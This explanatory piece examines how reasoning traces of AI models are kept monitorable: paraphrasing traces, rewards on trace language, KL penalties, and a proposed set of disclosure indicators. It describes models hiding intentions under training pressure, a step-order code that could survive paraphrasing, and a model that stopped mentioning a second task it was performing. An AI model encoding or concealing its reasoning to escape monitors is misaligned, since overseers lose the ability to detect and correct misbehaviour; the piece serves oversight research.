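Training on paraphrased traces is meant to prevent encoded reasoning. Another model rewords each trace before it enters the training set, so the student never learns the original wording. Rewording is more effective before the answer is generated, because the model then has to answer from the reworded text, and the filter keeps the trace only if the answer is correct. Shorthand that the rewriter can't interpret will be garbled and usually lead to a wrong answer. If the rewriter can interpret it, the student learns the plain version instead. A code in the order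 of the steps could survive both the rewording and the filter.

Paraphrasing also has drawbacks. If the rewriter drops a necessary number from 5% of otherwise successful traces, and those then fail, a 90% success rate falls to 85.5%. Training on rewritten traces can change what a model's own traces reveal. Although DeepSeek produced a model with readable reasoning by starting from paraphrased traces, when Yong and colleagues retrained a model on restyled traces, it became much less likely to mention a second task it was carrying out.

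### Should developers train on the trace?

Developers disagree about whether to reward reasoning for how it looks. DeepSeek rewarded traces for language and harmlessness, but didn't apply its helpfulness reward model to them, to limit interference with the reasoning. When graders saw traces during training at OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies described it as an accident.

The case for direct pressure is that doing nothing is also risky. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model drifted despite its clean starting data, and in the 2019 translation experiment a reward for fluency improved both languages. A monitor can't do much with an unreadable trace, so a developer who avoids all pressure for fear of concealment may lose the information anyway.

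The case against this training is that it changes whatever is easiest to change, so a model may learn to write nicer text without altering what it computes. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content pushes models to hide their intentions while keeping the behaviour, and the experiments on penalties suggest the same. Strange text is also a useful warning to monitors, and training it away removes that warning even if the cause remains.

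Sceptics can cite DeepSeek's own account of R1. The company chose the model's first-person, conversational style mainly because users find it engaging. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this style may create unwarranted trust, and that it reflects their engineering more than any humanlike intelligence.

Whether a reward encourages a model to hide its intentions depends on what it measures. The language reward scores "I will exploit the test" the same as any other English sentence, so it gives the model no direct reason to leave that statement out. A language model asked to judge readability may give a trace a lower score because its content is alarming. Simple counting rewards are safer in this respect, but easier to satisfy with empty text.

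| Remedy | What it adds to the selection of traces | Could it favour concealment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restarting, or adding human traces | No judgement of the model's own traces | It adds no direct pressure to conceal |
| KL penalty | Likeness to the reference model | Slightly, if the reference would rarely mention the misbehaviour |
| Language reward | Share of words in one language | Little |
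| Step check | Correctness of the steps it can read | It may favour vagueness, but has no view on motives |
| Loss masking | Which parts of an example the model learns | Only if the masked parts are revealing |
| Paraphrasing | The rewriter's choice of words | Yes, if the rewriter tidies awkward content away |
| Counterfactual simulation | How well the trace predicts behaviour | It works against concealment of the influences it tests |
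| Judge of readability or harmlessness | The judge's opinion of the text | Yes |

The KL penalty has little effect at the strength DeepSeek used. Suppose explicit statements of a hack appear in one in a million of the reference model's traces and one in ten of the trained model's. The penalty on those statements comes to about 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The objection is therefore strongest against judges that assess the trace's content, and weak against restarting, human data and simple checks of form. The most interesting exception is counterfactual simulation, which puts direct pressure on the trace but rewards disclosure.

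One compromise is to shape the traces early, before the model has learned anything it might hide, and leave them alone afterwards. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that the effect wouldn't last without some continuing constraint. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a readability reward and one without, and compare them at equal accuracy. If errors planted in the traces changed the answers equally often in both, and neither had become better at answering without a trace, the model trained for readability would probably still be relying on its trace as much as the other. DeepSeek's published comparison covers only language and benchmark scores, so it can't settle the dispute.

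### Disclosure

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these methods a developer has used or how well they worked. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman proposed that developers of leading models publish five indicators, ideally every quarter or with each release. They chose the five from 21 candidates, which they scored on qualities such as how informative each one is and whether an outsider could verify it. At least one of the five covers each condition that monitoring depends on.

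| Condition | What developers would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| The trace exists and the model needs it | Access to raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's reasoning | Results of several faithfulness tests, before and after post-training |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful actions that escape the monitor |
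| The trace adds something | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone |

Access comes first because people outside the company can't reproduce the other scores without the traces. Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators, because competitors could train on raw traces and some traces contain dangerous information.

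Davies and Bearman also audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully disclosed the last indicator but only partly disclosed the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each, but for those four the disclosures were partial, such as results from a single domain. The companies' tests also differ too much to compare directly.

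The proposal deliberately leaves out training pressure on traces. Davies and Bearman prefer to measure the result because outsiders often can't verify how a company trained its model, and companies consider those details commercially sensitive. Without them, the legibility score is hard to interpret. A score of 3.9 is reassuring if nobody trained for it, but less so if a judge rewarded readable text throughout training. The faithfulness tests before and after post-training would detect some of the difference.

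Other proposals address this gap more directly. According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan call for closer scrutiny of training practices that might encourage opaque reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues ask developers to report externally verified figures for opaque serial depth and to publish a policy on architectures that could reduce monitorability.

Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability, which it had disclosed itself, but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be enough, but argue that a visible decline in monitorability at least gives researchers and policymakers something to respond to.
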